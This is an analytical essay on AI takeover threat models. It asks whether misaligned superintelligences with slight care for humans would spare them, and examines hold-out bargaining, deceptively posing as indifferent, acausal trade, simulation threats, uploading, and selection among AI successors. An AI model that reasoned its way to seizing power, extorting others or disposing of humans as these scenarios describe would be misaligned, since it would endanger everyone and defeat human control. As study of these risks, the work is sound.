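Securing human survival is also harder than securing flourishing galaxies because a single AI can prevent it. If one person in Forethought's example breaks the agreement, the others lose one galaxy in a million, but if one AI boils the oceans before the other 19 have moved people into shelters, everyone dies. Greenblatt notes that if even some AIs want to expand quickly, rapid expansion will happen unless the AIs coordinate or the others actively fight it.

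Every AI that can wreck Earth can therefore in effect veto human survival, and one that doesn't care about humans can demand resources in return for not doing so. Suppose 19 AIs each value human survival at 10⁻¹⁰ of total resources and a twentieth, the hold-out, doesn't value it at all. Together, the 19 would give up as much as 1.9 billionths of the total to keep humans alive. Sparing humans uses up one billionth, including fair compensation for the hold-out's own delay. The hold-out can demand almost all of the remaining 0.9 billionths, and the others would still rather agree than let humans die.

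Two hold-outs are more than twice as bad as one. The 18 AIs that care about humans have only 0.8 billionths between them to offer after covering the delay. If each hold-out demands half a billionth, the total is one billionth, which is more than the others will give, and humans die unless someone backs down. An AI that cares about humans may also pretend to be a hold-out. If the others believe it, it receives resources for agreeing to something it wanted anyway, but it reduces the amount available to offer and adds another demand.

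If an AI speeds up only to get compensation from the others, its demand is a threat, and they might do better to refuse. But they may struggle to distinguish that AI from one that would have expanded anyway, especially if it has been careful to look indifferent from the start.

The 18 or 19 AIs could also restrain the hold-outs by force. This makes sense if the fighting would destroy less than the hold-outs are demanding, which here is under a billionth of everything. Only an overwhelmingly strong coalition could win with so little destruction. But a coalition strong enough to take everything from a pro-human outsider could also make an indifferent outsider wait a month. Whether a coalition this strong shuts the pro-human AI out of the bargaining or protects humans from everyone else depends on whether its members care about humans.

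### Whether many AIs are better than one

People often feel safer imagining a future with many powerful AIs than one with a single ruler. *Value fragility* is the claim that even slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when powerful agents pursue them to extremes. On this view, an AI with values slightly unlike yours would create a future that you consider nearly worthless. In examining this claim, Carlsmith asks whether people should feel safer with many AIs, or whether a future shaped by many AIs, each with slightly wrong values and none with yours, would be nearly worthless too.

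He doesn't see a strong reason to expect the many to do better. Suppose the AIs divide up the universe, and each pursues its own goal in its own region. The result might be a mixture of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is no better for humans than paperclips alone. If the AIs merge instead, their successor is again a single agent with the wrong values. (Carlsmith doesn't take it for granted that real AIs would merge. He thinks that this prediction needs evidence of its own.)

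Carlsmith considers three reasons why having many AIs might help. First, with more AIs, there is a better chance that one has exactly the right values, but that chance may still be tiny if the range of right values is very small. Second, rivals might keep each other from pursuing their goals to extremes. He struggles to find a convincing example of this, since an agent with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has. Third, AIs with different values might influence each other in some healthier way than by dividing up territory. He thinks this idea deserves more study, but it isn't clear why the result would be better for someone whose values none of the AIs shares.

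Carlsmith's doubts about a flourishing future are more convincing than his doubts about survival. An AI doesn't need exactly the right values to spare humans, and the generous AI among the 20 spared them using a millionth of its resources. Having more AIs raises the chance that at least one is like that, but also the chance that at least one will wreck Earth whatever the others offer. If each of 20 AIs independently has a 5% chance of being that determined to wreck Earth, there is about a 64% chance that at least one is.

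The most detailed case for having many parties comes from work on *moral trade*, in which people with different values make deals that each considers an improvement. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* divides the people who might hold power after AI transforms the world into three types:

- "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings.
- "Rivals" want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched space.
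- "Easygoers" want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about the rest.

If space is auctioned, the easygoers bid up prices near home and leave distant galaxies cheap. The bodhisattvas and rivals then split the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another one in 10,000 is a rival, the bodhisattvas can expect half the universe once enough people share power. Their average share would be about 43% if 10,000 random people shared power, but only 0.2% if 20 did, because a group that small would almost certainly contain no bodhisattvas.

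This result is the opposite of the one in Carlsmith's examples because most of the parties here are easy to satisfy. A value that one person in 10,000 holds can gain half the universe if hardly anyone else wants the distant parts. Forethought finds that a few bodhisattvas no longer add much if more than a tenth of people are rivals. In that case, the best hope is a value that everyone holds weakly, as with the million galaxy owners.

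Forethought's best guess is that *m*, the value of the shared good relative to the private one, lies between a millionth and 1, with every factor of ten equally likely. A group of 20 would then have about a 22% chance of being large enough to make a deal worthwhile, compared with 50% for a group of a thousand. Twenty AIs may therefore be too few to fund a flourishing universe, but they would be enough to save existing humans if each cared as much as in the earlier example.

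Smaller groups might also make rival deals. Suppose the 20 AIs come from four companies, five from each, and every AI values flourishing people at 10% of its private goal. If all 20 cooperate on flourishing people, each gets twice what it would get alone. But if the five AIs from each company also share some odd goal that they value at 50% of their private goals, cooperating on that gives each of them two and a half times what it would get alone, so they would all choose the odd goals.

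The largest assumption in *The value of moral diversity* is that the parties differ about as much as randomly chosen humans do. Forethought acknowledges that members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike. AIs that a few companies trained on similar data may be too, so 20 of them might offer only two or three independent chances of getting one that cares about humans. Nearly all randomly chosen humans would also want humanity to survive, and we can't assume that of AIs.

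The auction also depends on powerful parties respecting each other's property. A coalition that can seize a bodhisattva's galaxies doesn't need to outbid it for them. The trading model works best if some authority protects small owners. A small pro-human AI would need the same protection to avoid being left out.

Having more parties can also reduce spending on a shared good if they don't cooperate. Forethought finds this when people's private wants have diminishing returns. A single ruler can satisfy their private wants and have plenty left over for others, whereas a million separate owners each have private wants to satisfy first. The worst arrangement for humans may therefore be many AIs that each care a little about humans but can't make or enforce agreements.

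### Outside buyers

An AI that cares nothing about humans might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. After a takeover, nobody on Earth could make such an offer, but someone elsewhere might.

In the simplest case of an outside buyer, an AI that spreads through space might eventually meet aliens who sympathise with the species that built it. If it had kept humans alive, or at least saved scans of their brains, it could sell the humans or the scans to the aliens for something it wanted. Soares accepts that this might happen, but points out that humans wouldn't be the ones trading with the AI. They would already have lost their part of the universe and would be relying on "the competence and compassion of aliens".

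A stranger version is *acausal trade*, a deal between parties who can never communicate. Each keeps its side only because it predicts that the other will too. Suppose a human civilisation in some unreachable part of the universe, or in another quantum branch, builds an AI that shares its values. That civilisation could make some paperclips in its own galaxies if it predicts that paperclip maximisers elsewhere will spare their humans in return. A maximiser that values paperclips wherever they exist, and that predicts this offer, has a reason to accept.

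The successful civilisation could also simulate newly powerful AIs and reward those that spare their simulated humans. An AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation might then spare humans just in case. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson on the SL4 mailing list, and defends the idea against Soares, who had argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that no such scheme would save humanity.

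Soares's main objection is that a civilisation that cares about distant strangers could spend its resources on countless other species or projects instead of giving the AI paperclips to spare humans. He asks why it would choose humans over giant gold obelisks. Even if many civilisations care a little, they may divide their resources among so many causes that they never offer enough to save humans.

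Transaction costs make trade harder still, because the buyer and the AI each have to predict what the other will do. Neither has an obvious reason to buy from the other. A paperclip maximiser can most easily get more paperclips in its own universe, where it can make them without relying on anyone. A kind civilisation can most easily create happy people in places where a friendly AI is already in charge.

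Soares also doubts that simulations would fool a superintelligence. Reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation its creators could run, and an AI might test whether it was in a simulation by solving problems that need that much power. Even if it remained unsure, it would have no particular reason to think that the simulators wanted it to be kind. They might reward AIs for pursuing their own goals well, or for making corkscrews. If the simulators planned to punish AIs that killed humans, he expects a capable AI would ignore the plan because it would be a threat.

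Several of these objections are strongest against large requests. In one of Soares's examples, humans want half the universe from a paperclip maximiser and promise to give it 1% of the universe in the worlds where they win. The AI can take everything now or accept the equivalent of 51%, so it takes everything. But if the humans want only to survive, the AI gives up a billionth of the universe, and promising it a much smaller share in return could be enough.

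How much smaller depends on how often civilisations succeed. Suppose that a fraction *p* of civilisations like humanity keep control of their AIs, and that each of the others needs a buyer to pay the full cost of sparing its people, *c*. Every successful civilisation then has to spend

c × (1 − p)/p

of its universe. If *c* is a billionth and one civilisation in a hundred succeeds, each has to spend about a ten-millionth of what it has. Soares's transaction costs could multiply the price by a thousand, and it would still be only a ten-thousandth. But if just one in a billion succeeds, each would have to give up its entire universe, even without transaction costs. The hope for outside buyers therefore depends on alignment not being too hard elsewhere.

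Greenblatt accepts that almost every possible buyer may have better uses for its resources. But he thinks a tiny fraction of them would be enough if they spent a meaningful share of their resources, and he considers it very likely that somebody powerful cares about this. The AI also has to find the argument persuasive, which he doesn't take for granted. Soares replied that Greenblatt's probabilities seemed high for such a specific outcome, and that most versions would involve something people would call death. A buyer who wants brain scans, for example, has no reason to bargain for bodies to be kept alive.

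*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is a related proposal that needs no buyer. It applies to agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere. Forethought argues that such an agent has a strong reason to spend resources on things that many others value, because whether it contributes or free-rides, it should expect huge numbers of similar agents to do the same.

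Suppose a superintelligence cares slightly about *any* species that builds an AI. By sparing humans, it gets evidence that similar AIs across the universe are sparing their own creators, so one short delay is worth far more to it. An AI that cares only about the humans on this Earth gains nothing extra, because other AIs' choices affect other species. The same reasoning could also make free riding much less appealing if the 20 slightly caring AIs were copies of one system that had drifted apart, since each might expect the rest to decide as it did. But Forethought's writers disagree about how large these effects are, and an AI that doesn't treat its choices as evidence about what other AIs do would ignore them.

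When a reader asked how much of his hope that AIs would care slightly about humans came from trade, Greenblatt guessed 60%, with 40% from AIs caring about humans for their own sake, but said he didn't really know. Christiano also thinks reasons like trade matter more than an AI's own kindness, insofar as the two can be separated. Both are judging by intuition, since nobody has any evidence about what distant civilisations would buy. If they are wrong about trade, estimates of human survival that depend on it should fall considerably.

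Even a willing buyer would have to deal with hold-outs. An offer of paperclips gives an AI that wants staples no reason to slow down, and if that AI can wreck Earth on its own, a deal with the paperclip AI won't save anyone. The buyer would have to offer every dangerous AI something it wanted, or give one AI enough to compensate or restrain the rest. A merged AI would be much simpler to bargain with, because it would gain from an offer of anything its weighted objective included.

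## What a preserved pro-human term would deliver

A pro-human term can keep its full weight through a merger and still produce an outcome people would hate. The weight sets how much the merged AI will give up to satisfy the term, but the term's content determines what the AI has to do. Any resources the AI uses for humans are unavailable for the other factions' goals, so it looks for the outcome that satisfies the term with the fewest resources. If a faction wanted only for the human genome to survive, storing DNA in a freezer would be enough.

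The other factions would be keeping to the bargain, because the pro-human faction would get exactly what it values. The people themselves might still have many complaints, since no faction was bargaining for what they wanted.

### From an intact Earth to a stored scan

How an AI would preserve humans depends on what its pro-human term refers to. By Greenblatt's figures for Redwood Research, keeping Earth intact would take more of the AI's resources than sheltering people on a ruined Earth, and shelters would take more than uploads. One of his readers added a fourth option, storing the brain scans without ever running them, which would take even fewer resources.

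| What the pro-human term depends on | Cheapest outcome that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The information that makes up each person | Stored scans |
| Human minds that go on thinking | Running uploads |
| Living human bodies | Shelters |
| What people want for themselves | Whatever they would accept, which for many means keeping their bodies |
| Something that resembles humans | New beings made for the purpose, with no need for anyone now alive |

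The last row may be the most likely to go wrong. One reader suspected that an AI could satisfy a wish for living humans with a fake that takes few resources, much as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet.

Many terms would be less clear-cut than these and would count some outcomes as partly satisfactory. Suppose a term scores an intact Earth at 1, shelters at 0.9 and running uploads at 0.5. Greenblatt mostly gives upper limits for the resources required, so this example assumes round numbers of a billionth of all resources for Earth, a tenth of a billionth for shelters and a trillionth for uploads. Under the weighted-sum rule, the merged AI moves to a higher-scoring outcome if the gain in score, multiplied by the term's weight, exceeds the extra fraction of resources required.

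| Weight on the pro-human term | What people get |
|---|---|
| Below 2 trillionths | Nothing |
| From 2 trillionths to about a quarter of a billionth | Uploads |
| From there to 9 billionths | Shelters |
| Above 9 billionths | An intact Earth |

If the term counts uploading as death and scores it at 0, the AI builds shelters at any weight between about a ninth of a billionth and 9 billionths. People are then better off at a weight of, say, a fifth of a billionth, because they get shelters instead of being uploaded. But at a twentieth of a billionth everyone dies, although a term that scored uploading high enough would have preserved them as uploads.

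Greenblatt suggests that the AI could make the shelters less grim as its industry grows. He estimates that a star would eventually take less than one part in 10²⁰ of all resources. On that estimate, a pro-human term with a weight of a billionth would be enough to secure a star for people if having it raised the term's score by just a hundred-billionth. So if a patient AI left people in bunkers forever, the likely reason would be that its pro-human term assigned no value to their comfort, rather than that comfort took too many resources.

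A term can also cover more than human welfare. Another reader pointed out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people, and protecting them all would take far more resources. Greenblatt accepted the point, though he thought it natural for an AI to care more about what humans want. Moving the ocean's animals into shelters would be hard, so an AI with this broader term would have more reason to leave Earth alone. If Greenblatt is right that even leaving Earth alone would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, people might do better under the broader term, provided it has enough weight.

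### Whether an AI would choose uploads or storage

Greenblatt had earlier guessed that keeping people physically alive would take at most about a thousand times the resources of uploading them. One reader doubted this, because feeding and housing people for generations seemed to require far more than putting scans "on ice" and switching them on if a buyer appeared. Greenblatt replied that upkeep hardly matters next to the initial delay, which is about as long whether the AI scans people or shelters them. The reader came to agree about the resources required but still expected storage or uploading.

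One reason was that scans keep the AI's options open if it hopes to sell humans to aliens or other distant buyers, because it can rebuild the people and even the solar system later. It would lose only buyers who insisted on an uninterrupted original solar system, which seemed to the reader an oddly specific thing to want. Some buyers might even prefer a pristine copy to a population that had spent millions of years developing in poor conditions. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as killing them.

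They also disagreed about what a slightly nice AI would do. Greenblatt thinks it quite natural for such an AI to follow a rule like "don't upload people who would consider it death, unless there is no better option." Following the rule takes few extra resources. The reader objected that preserving people exactly as they are is only one of many things a nice AI might do. It might decide that it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought. Distant buyers might respect human choices about as much as people respect the choices of trees.

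Greenblatt is right that moving from uploads to shelters would take few resources, less than a tenth of a billionth of the total with the round numbers above. But that doesn't give the AI a reason to spend them. The pro-human term has to count people's refusal as a loss, and neither Greenblatt nor the reader had evidence about how often it would. The comparison with trees does leave out the useful fact that people can refuse.

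Consent is also hard to define. In Greenblatt's notes, an upload doesn't count as death if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. The reader imagined an AI that offers people a choice between dying, living modestly in the physical world and being uploaded with a thousand times the standard of living. Most might choose uploading, but the AI would have set up the choice. If a term depends on consent, the other factions gain from an AI that gets consent using few resources. Greenblatt's notes count uploading as death if an AI rewires people's brains to approve of it, which rules out the crudest method. Another participant in the discussion thought many people, especially religious ones, would find being uploaded and traded to an alien zoo more frightening than dying.

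Greenblatt agrees that a scan that is never run amounts to death. He expects that an AI which made uploads would run them if it had any motive to, because running a few would take almost no resources on a cosmic scale. That seems right, but a term that depends only on preserving information gives the AI no such motive. Soares has raised stranger possibilities, such as aliens who buy several copies of the same person, start them billions of years later or distort their minds first.

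### Why people alive today may not be the optimum

Soares expects an AI's other preferences to distort a weak preference about humans, so he doubts that existing people would be the best way to satisfy the distorted preference. If they were, he thinks the outcome would probably be unpleasant.

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he compares this with human plans for nature, suggesting that people who decided to preserve the environment might also want to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust nature to their taste. An AI that treated humanity the same way would end up with a facsimile of it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* similarly suggests that even quite conservation-minded people might edit out the mosquitoes that kill children, or make burrowing larvae give their hosts an anaesthetic.

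Such edits could pile up under the weighted-sum rule. Suppose the pro-human term has a weight of a millionth, and a small change to everyone's personality lowers its score by 1%. This lowers the merged AI's weighted total by a hundred-millionth. The AI makes the change if any other motive adds more than that to the total. The same test then applies to the next change. After fifty such changes, the score has fallen by half, even though the AI has valued humans throughout.

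The supplement also assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for its destruction. It might satisfy people's spite along with their kindness, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might put digitised brains in a simulated world and leave them alone, in which case whoever first gained control of that world would rule it until the stars went out.

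These examples are illustrations, not forecasts. The writers mainly expect that AIs won't pick up such a preference at all. Several of the examples also leave many people alive.

Another page of the supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, considers AIs that value something humans happen to have or make. Its main example is an AI that values symmetry. Even if the AI had an odd notion of symmetry that ranked humans highly, it could do better by cloning the most symmetrical person alive, and it could keep more clones by using fewer resources to store each one. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat did much the same to chickens. They bred birds that lay faster, kept them in awful conditions because it was cheaper, and produced some with breasts too heavy for them to walk. The page applies this argument to the plan by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, to build an AI that cares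 about truth and curiosity in the hope that it would find humans worth keeping.

This argument is convincing for an AI that values symmetry or truth, because humans are only a means to those and the AI can find better means. It's much less convincing for an AI that cares about the people themselves. The page also makes this exception. It attributes the pressure to treat chickens better to people who care directly about chickens, and it treats an AI that specifically cared about human welfare as a different case.

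### Care for what existing people want

The best reply to Soares uses Christiano's definition of kindness, which concerns what existing agents want, so an AI can't satisfy it by replacing them. Under this definition, small edits to people could also lower the term's score much more. If people refuse to have their personalities changed, forcing the change on them might lower the score from 1 to 0 rather than 0.99. Another motive would then have to be worth a millionth to outweigh the term, a hundred times as much as before.

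Christiano defends this kind of care with a story about a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. The creatures can talk, their preferences are about as coherent as human ones, and humans have no reason to kill them. One of them fears that humans will have such strong opinions about how to improve the creatures' society that the result will be as bad as murder. Christiano thinks this fear would be misplaced, since attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve ideas such as autonomy and self-determination. Humans could avoid killing the creatures without a full theory of what they would want after ideal reflection.

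Soares's concern was that people might endorse each step of a long series of changes and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. A teenager with a silly philosophy might commit to it permanently if given the power. It is also unclear whether an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences should let the baby grow up. Another participant in that discussion proposed that a helper who isn't sure can leave the weaker party alone. That would protect people from well-meant meddling, but the AI can't leave everything alone, because it also has to stop its own industry from killing them.

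Some of Greenblatt's readers doubted his suggestion that humans would leave weaker aliens alone. One thought humans might upload the aliens anyway because the benefits would be so large. Another imagined a planet of conscious paperclip-lovers whose conventional morality says that the best possible future is one where they build a paperclip maximiser and die along with their children. This reader predicted that a significant faction of humanity would demand violent intervention.

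The paperclip planet shows that humans don't respect other agents' preferences without limit. But humans would be intervening there to save the children, and ordinary human life gives an AI far less reason to intervene. An AI that tried to respect human preferences would probably notice that people want to stay alive, even if it got many of their other preferences wrong.

### Rival small wishes about humans

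If a motive worth a millionth of an AI's resources can save humanity, another motive of the same size can doom it. One of Greenblatt's readers listed eight other things that an AI might slightly want to do with Earth, including growing the economy, curing cancer, making the planet beautiful and giving a personal assistant lots of rewarding work. Any of them might kill everyone if done thoroughly enough. Christiano mentions AIs that want Earth in particular as a giant data centre, or that don't like humans very much.

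Suppose survival has a weight *w* and the rival wish has a weight *v*. Sparing humans costs *c* and granting the rival wish costs *k*, both as fractions of all resources. If the AI can't do both, it spares humans only if

w − c > v − k.

When human survival and a rival wish that conflicts with it would each use very few resources, the one with the larger weight wins. For example, if survival has a weight of two millionths, the rival wish has a weight of three millionths, and each would use a billionth of the resources, humans die even though survival has 2,000 times the weight needed to justify the resources it would use.

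Suppose all eight of the reader's alternatives were present, each was incompatible with survival and with the others, and all nine weights were drawn from the same range. Survival would then have the largest weight only one time in nine. Its chances would be worse if the eight could be satisfied together, because it would then have to outweigh all of them combined.

Greenblatt's answer is that most such wishes don't rule out survival, because an AI can cheaply keep humans alive while doing something else that destroys Earth. Let *e* be the extra cost of sparing people once the AI has decided to grant the rival wish. It spares them if

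w > e,

and the size of *v* no longer matters. An AI that wants a data centre where Earth is can put people in shelters first, for less than a billionth of its resources. If it wants improved humans, it can make altered copies and leave the originals alone. But if it wants there to be no humans, or no unaltered ones, there is nothing to share and the larger weight wins.

A term that counts survivors would do little to protect a small number of people if the AI had another use for them. Suppose an AI wants a thousand human subjects for harmful experiments, and its survival term, with a weight of two millionths, measures the fraction of eight billion people who live. Losing a thousand people lowers the weighted total by only a quarter of a trillionth, so almost any desire for subjects would outweigh it. The other 7,999,999,000 people would be safe. A term that gave each person a right to refuse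 could prevent the experiments.

Redwood Research's notes give about an 8% chance that active motives cause many deaths and a 4% chance that they cause extinction. Greenblatt calls such motives unlikely but not impossible. AIs might acquire them because humans are so prominent in training, and an AI could adopt a crude proxy for what its trainers wanted. Distant parties might also reward AIs for harming humans, perhaps as extortion, which would probably produce outcomes worse than death. He thinks a small pro-human term is unlikely to prevent many of these deaths, though a large one could.

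He keeps the estimate low partly because he thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably endorse something less specific than a fixation on the people now alive. The same reflection could also weaken a *kind* wish about them. But the kind wish may follow from a general respect for existing agents, which covers humans without singling them out. It's harder to think of a general principle that would lead an AI to harm this particular group.

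Spite seems even less likely. Christiano sees little in the training of current kinds of AI that would reward it, whereas evolution was more likely to produce it in humans. Someone replying to him suggested that it might still appear if developers trained AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or tried to give them a sense of justice and ended up giving them a taste for punishment.

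An AI doesn't need to dislike humans to have a strong reason to kill them, though. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees with Greenblatt's spread of outcomes and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Levin argues that people would fight back, and that industry is unlikely to kill them while they stand by, because that would require them to lose all their power almost instantly. If people do fight, a small pro-human term has to outweigh much more than a month's delay. If killing everyone would raise an AI's chance of keeping control by one in 10,000, then for an AI that values resources linearly, doing so is worth a ten-thousandth of everything it hopes to gain, or a hundred times as much as a pro-human term with a weight of a millionth.

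## How the weight can change before and after a deal

The bargains described so far began with a pro-human term of a given size and ended when the parties agreed. But AIs may build many generations of other AIs before anyone can make a binding deal, and later generations may care less about humans. After a deal, new evidence can change how much weight the pro-human term gets, and a strong faction may stop honouring parts of the deal it no longer needs to accept.

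### Selection before anyone can make a deal

Eli Tyre argues that natural selection would act on AIs that build their own successors, much as it acts on animals. Raymond Arnold quotes Tyre's argument, from an answer on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under his essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025). Some AIs will care about humans more than others, and some will be more careful about what they build. The AIs that are best at seizing resources, and that build successors with the same talent, will become more common. Caring about people probably doesn't help an AI win this competition, so Tyre expects very slight care to be especially easy to lose.

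The selection would stop if the AIs could make binding agreements, perhaps by merging their utility functions or handing decisions to code they had all checked. It would also stop if one AI got far enough ahead to rule the rest. Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate, because burning up the universe's resources in a race seems dumb. The outcome for humans depends on how many generations pass before they learn.

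How quickly selection removes a small concern for humans depends on how much that concern slows an AI's growth. Christiano thought that selection would be close to nil if the loss were tiny, and the arithmetic supports this. If AIs that care about humans grow by a billionth less in each generation than other AIs, their numbers take about 700 million generations to halve relative to the rest. If they grow by 1% less, this takes about 70 generations, and after a thousand generations their relative numbers have fallen by a factor of about 23,000.

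If all AIs pause together to build shelters for humans, they lose roughly a billionth of the resources at stake. An AI that pauses alone loses far more. If its industry doubles every month, a one-month pause leaves it half the size it would have been, while its rivals keep growing. This sets it back as much as growing 1% more slowly for 70 generations.

Slight care could also disappear by accident. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of building a successor that lacks it, and no later successor regains it. After 100 generations, only about 37% of the lineages would still care, even if caring never put any of them at a disadvantage.

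### Patience as a defence

Tyre partly answers his own argument by saying that a patient AI with good strategic judgement can do whatever is best for gaining resources and put off acting on its other values until the far future, when it can make secure agreements. Until then it behaves like an AI that only wants power, so it is at no disadvantage in competition. Someone who replied to Tyre made the same point and added that an AI can recognise this argument itself and protect its short-term survival for the sake of its long-term goals.

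Tyre answered that selection can favour useful values or good long-term planning, and that an AI with enough of one can manage with less of the other. He expects the first AIs to be short-sighted and somewhat incoherent, as people are. Selection would then act mostly on values in the early generations, which is when slight care for humans would be most at risk.

Patience protects some pro-human values much better than others. An AI that wants to fill galaxies with flourishing people can wait a million years and still find nearly all the galaxies there. But an AI that cares about the people alive today can't wait, because they may all die before it wins the race, even if its values stay intact. A weighted-sum merger did the opposite and favoured the wish to save existing people.

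A patient AI might compromise by scanning people's brains early and reviving them later, but even that takes time to organise. The person who replied to Tyre accepted that in an all-out race, building shelters before the oceans boil could mean giving up too much for an AI that cares about humans only a millionth or a billionth as much as about everything else. This person was still optimistic that the AIs would coordinate before things got that bad. Redwood Research's notes mention that several kinds of preference could make an AI act as if it had a high discount rate, even if "impatient" isn't quite the right word. A race can have the same effect on a patient AI.

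### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

Arnold argues that slight care would probably fail even if the arrival of superintelligence went remarkably well. Among other hopeful assumptions, he supposes that superintelligent AIs are somewhat nice and agree to protect Earth, that experiments on weaker systems give useful warnings about stronger ones, and that defensive technology stops any AI that tries to grow explosively. But in his scenario, nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority controls the solar system. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. Others might be uploaded with doubtful consent or have to change themselves beyond recognition to keep up.

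His reasoning draws on the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least one lineage will be "grabby", meaning it tries to spread as fast as it can. This does little harm while unused resources are plentiful. By the time the AIs run out of untouched matter in the solar system, the grabbier lineages hold more matter than the rest.

Hanson calls the present the "dream time". For most of history, when there was more food, the population grew until it consumed the extra. In recent centuries wealth has grown faster than population, leaving people with a surplus to spend on strangers and on beautiful, inefficient buildings. Arnold expects AI lineages to bring back the older pattern.

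The AIs could agree to prevent this, and Arnold thinks they probably would if those with decent values were still dominant. But they think so fast that a year's delay could mean hundreds or thousands of subjective years for them. By then, some AIs might still care about subtle and interesting things but not about whether their successors did, so they wouldn't spend resources on a coalition to preserve that care.

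Earth would also be a larger share of the available resources in a crowded solar system than on a cosmic scale. It intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but it contains about 0.2% of the planets' total mass. To an AI that is short of matter and can't yet reach other stars, sparing Earth may look like a serious sacrifice.

Arnold describes himself as only moderately confident. He considers his starting assumptions unrealistic, and the 80-year figure too, because he expects reality to be worse. His readers raised several objections:

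- One pointed out that if AIs can build an unbeatable defence around a region of space, then humans who are outcompeted lose the rest of the universe but don't go extinct.
- Another said that AIs might turn out to be aligned even though nobody had a method that justified confidence in them beforehand. Arnold replied that his essay wasn't arguing against that view.
- A third doubted that keeping humans in charge would help. Humans carried out the colonial conquests that Arnold uses as examples, so a large enough difference in power may be sufficient for disaster without any evolution among AIs.
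- A fourth preferred to "muddle through", because nobody has described a safe way to build the alternative, an authority powerful enough to police all future AIs. Someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 could not have planned for nuclear weapons and the internet, and an authority set up today might be cruel as well as permanent.

The point about defence most weakens the claim that people will die. Arnold answers that no defence could hold out against whoever first seized the resources of whole stars and galaxies. That may be true eventually, but not within the 80 years he is discussing. Nothing can travel more than 40 light years out and back in that time, so the attackers would have little more than the resources of the solar system and a few nearby stars. His argument is stronger as a reason to secure Earth's protection early than as a forecast of when people will die.

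Arnold also considered sending uploaded humans to every star before the grabby AIs set off. He wasn't satisfied with this plan because the two groups might fight a destructive war, and some of the humans would probably do horrible things to simulated minds.

### Weights that follow the better predictor

Suppose the AIs make a deal and build a merged agent. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the agent should give each party a fixed weight, but only if the parties agree about the probabilities. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI, proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) that if they disagree, the agent must shift weight towards whichever party better predicted what it observes.

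*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example that shows why fixed weights are inefficient. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they split it, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet, even though neither cares about the colour for its own sake.

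A robot with fixed weights can't settle this bet. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below one third, Bob does. Between those values, the robot always splits the cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but one person still expects at most 20.

The general rule follows from how each party judges a plan before the agent starts. Let w_h and w_o be the starting weights of the pro-human faction and the others. An efficient plan maximises

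w_h × E_h[U_h] + w_o × E_o[U_o],

where each party calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs. Each expectation is a sum over everything the agent might observe. A particular series of observations *x* contributes

w_h × P_h(x) × E_h[U_h | x] + w_o × P_o(x) × E_o[U_o | x],

where P_h(x) and P_o(x) are the probabilities that the two parties gave to *x* in advance, taking the agent's own actions as given. What the agent does after seeing *x* affects only this part of the total, so it should make this part as large as possible. It therefore acts as if the weights were now w_h × P_h(x) and w_o × P_o(x). The ratio between them has become

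(w_h / w_o) × (P_h(x) / P_o(x)).

If the parties share the same beliefs, the last fraction is always 1 and the weights never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The weights can change quickly. Suppose the agent observes 20 separate events, and that the pro-human faction had given each a probability of 0.5 while the others had given each 0.9. Every event divides the faction's relative weight by 1.8, so all 20 divide it by 1.8²⁰, or about 130,000. A faction that began with a thousandth of the weight now has about eight billionths. If sparing humans takes a billionth of the resources, that is still enough to save them, but four more such events would bring it below a billionth. A faction that began with a ten-thousandth would already have too little weight to save them.

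Better predictions increase a faction's weight. If the faction was right that each event had an even chance, about ten of the 20 would happen. That would multiply its relative weight by about 27,000, so a faction that started with a thousandth of the weight would end up with 96%. Even a faction that wanted to fill the stars with people, and previously had no hope of getting even one star, would then get nearly all of them against a single linear rival.

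The agent also judges what serves each party by that party's own beliefs about the world, updated on what the agent has observed. If the pro-human faction had badly wrong beliefs about what keeps people alive, the agent might try to protect humans by acting on those beliefs.

### Why a pro-human faction would accept the bet

Each party agrees to let the weights shift because it expects to win. Suppose a weak faction can bargain for only a 10% chance that the others will spare humanity. The others could decide by lottery, or they could pick an event that they think is 90% likely and the faction thinks is 50% likely, and promise to spare humanity if it doesn't happen. They expect to give up the same amount either way, but with the second option the faction thinks humanity has a 50% chance. If the others are right about the event, the chance is 10%, the same as with the lottery.

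A faction that could have had a guarantee has much more to lose. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the weight, and the agent will decide whether to spare humans after seeing which of 40 independent events happen. Again, the faction gives each event a probability of 0.5 and the others give each 0.9. Humans die if at least 36 of the 40 happen. The faction puts the chance of that at about one in ten million, so it might agree to the deal without much worry, but the chance is 63% if the others are right.

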